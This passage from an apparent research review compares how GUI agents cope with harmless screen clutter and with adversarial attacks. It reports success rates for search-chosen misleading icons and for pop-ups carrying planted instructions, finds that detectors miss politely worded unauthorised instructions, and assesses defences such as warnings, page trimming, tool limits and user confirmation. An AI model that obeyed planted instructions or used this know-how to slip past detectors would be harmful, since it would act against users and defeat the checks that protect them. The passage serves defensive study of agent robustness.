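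GPT-4o had looked safe with ordinary pop-ups, but it lost most of that advantage under attack. GLM-4v already followed ordinary pop-ups more than half the time, so an attack could not raise its rate as much.

The adversarial results cover only eight user goals. Judging by the percentages, they come from 24 to 45 screens per version, while the ordinary results come from 220. The two sets may differ in difficulty as well as in wording. A difference in difficulty probably doesn't explain all of GPT-4o's rise, which is large, but the exact size of the rise means little.

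Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, planted ordinary icons on 885 screenshots. The icons contained no harmful content or instructions, and the researchers didn't allow them to cover the right button. In one condition the icons and positions were random, and in the other an automated search chose them to mislead a model. These are the shares of screens on which a model missed the right element at least once during a series of attempts:

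| Model | Random icons | Chosen icons |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 22.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.6% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.4% | 31.7% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 17.3% | 40.0% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 23.4% | 51.7% |

The search chose these icons by testing them on UI-TARS, but they also worked on the other models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's miss rate rose from 7.0% of screens after one round of the search to 22.2% after five. The comparison with random icons is approximate because attempts were counted differently in the two conditions.

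The models almost never clicked on a random icon. Once UI-TARS had missed on a screen, it missed again in about 58% of later attempts, whether the icons were random or chosen by the search. But it clicked on a planted icon in 23% of those attempts with chosen icons, and in less than 1% with random ones. The random icons may mostly have exposed screens where the model was already unsure, and some misses may be ordinary variation between runs. The chosen icons drew clicks themselves, so they had the kind of lasting effect an adversary would look for.

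### Does resisting clutter predict resisting attacks?

Yang and colleagues' results suggest that models that resist clutter also tend to resist attacks when the clutter and the attack are alike. Across the nine models in their main results, those that coped best with random icons also coped best with icons chosen for an attack. The rank correlation, calculated from their figures, is about 0.92. A close relationship is unsurprising because both conditions test whether a model can find the right element among extra icons. The correlation is only weak evidence about whether a model that ignores a cookie banner will also ignore an instruction to visit a malicious website.

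Results from separate studies give some reason to doubt that. In Zhang and colleagues' MIRAGE-Bench, which used harmless pop-ups in text form, most models acted unfaithfully in at most about 2% of cases, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 15%, the highest rate. Kerboua and colleagues tested agents on pop-ups with planted instructions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed the instructions in 82% of attempts without a warning about possible attacks and in none with the warning, whereas GPT-4.1 followed them in 73% of attempts with the warning. So the model most easily distracted by harmless pop-ups was very good at refusing hostile ones once warned, although the two tests differed in many other ways.

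The effect of a model's size also seems to differ. Chen and colleagues found that large general models withstood ordinary phone interruptions better than models trained to operate phones. But Cuvin and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to manipulate with dark patterns. In their tests, the rate of unwanted outcomes rose from 38.5% for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to 73.7% for the 72-billion-parameter version.

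Part of that increase probably has a simpler cause, which is that the smallest model often got stuck before it could produce the unwanted outcome. It completed only 11.7% of the tasks, and in at least about half of its attempts it neither completed the task nor produced the unwanted outcome. A model that gets stuck before the checkout page, for example, can't buy premium shipping by mistake. SeeClick's low distraction rate on ordinary pop-ups was misleading for the same reason.

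In the injection competition, a model's family and training predicted its resistance better than its general capability did. This may be because developers train some models specifically to distrust instructions in web pages and tool results. Such training wouldn't necessarily help a model close a banner or choose between two hotels. No published study seems to have tested the same agents on full tasks, first with ordinary clutter and then with planted instructions, and compared the rankings. Until one does, a good score on either test is weak evidence about how an agent would do on the other.

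### Which defences help with both?

Defenses that detect or refuse embedded instructions don't help against a distractor that contains none. Kerboua and colleagues' pop-up test shows that even in an attack, refusing the instruction doesn't prevent the disruption. When warned, Claude 3.7 Sonnet never followed the planted instruction, but it completed only 20.2% of the tasks, compared with 58.8% without a pop-up. The pop-up still covered the page, as a harmless one would have.

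Stopping the agent when a detector finds an attack has a similar limit. In the same study, a detector that did this reduced both successful attacks and completed tasks to zero. It also raised false alarms, which lowered GPT-4.1's success on pages with no attack from 51.8% to 46.5%.

Detectors can also miss instructions that sound harmless. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested three detectors on an ordinary document containing a politely worded but unauthorised instruction. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average scores for the likelihood of an attack were 0.070, 0.005 and 0.003. At least one detector seems to have checked for harmful content rather than for text meant to direct the model. Such a detector would be even less likely to flag Yang and colleagues' icons.

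Removing irrelevant content can help against both benign distractors and injection attacks. When Kerboua and colleagues combined their page trimmer with a warning about attacks, the success rate of planted banners against GPT-4.1 fell from 32.4% to 0.9%, and the model's task success rose from 34.8% to 42.1%. The trimmer helped more against planted text that imitated a different but similar task, where GPT-4.1's success rose from 5.3% to 47.4%. It failed with pop-ups because it hid them from the agent without closing them.

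Pointing out a manipulative element to the agent also helps. Cuvin and colleagues' agents completed 23.4% of tasks with no defence, 42.6% with a general explanation of dark patterns, and 58.3% when a second model examined each page and identified the suspicious element. A second model could also point out the close button on a harmless pop-up, but the study didn't test that.

OWASP recommends giving agents fewer tools, with fewer functions and permissions, to limit the damage from unexpected and ambiguous outputs as well as manipulated ones. An agent that can't send email can't email a password to the wrong person, whether an attacker or a misread chat window caused the mistake. This protection requires removing the agent's ability to use the tool. Hiding the tool's definition until the agent searches for it shortens the context but doesn't reduce the possible damage. If the developer removes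 the permission but leaves the definition in place, the damage is limited, but the definition still clutters the context.

Asking the user to confirm payments, deletions and messages can also catch errors from either source. It won't save the time an agent loses on a detour, and it works only if the user can see the mistake. A user could easily approve "Hotel Aurora Ribeira, two nights, €268" without noticing the extra word. They would be more likely to catch it if the agent also pointed out that the name differs from the one they gave.
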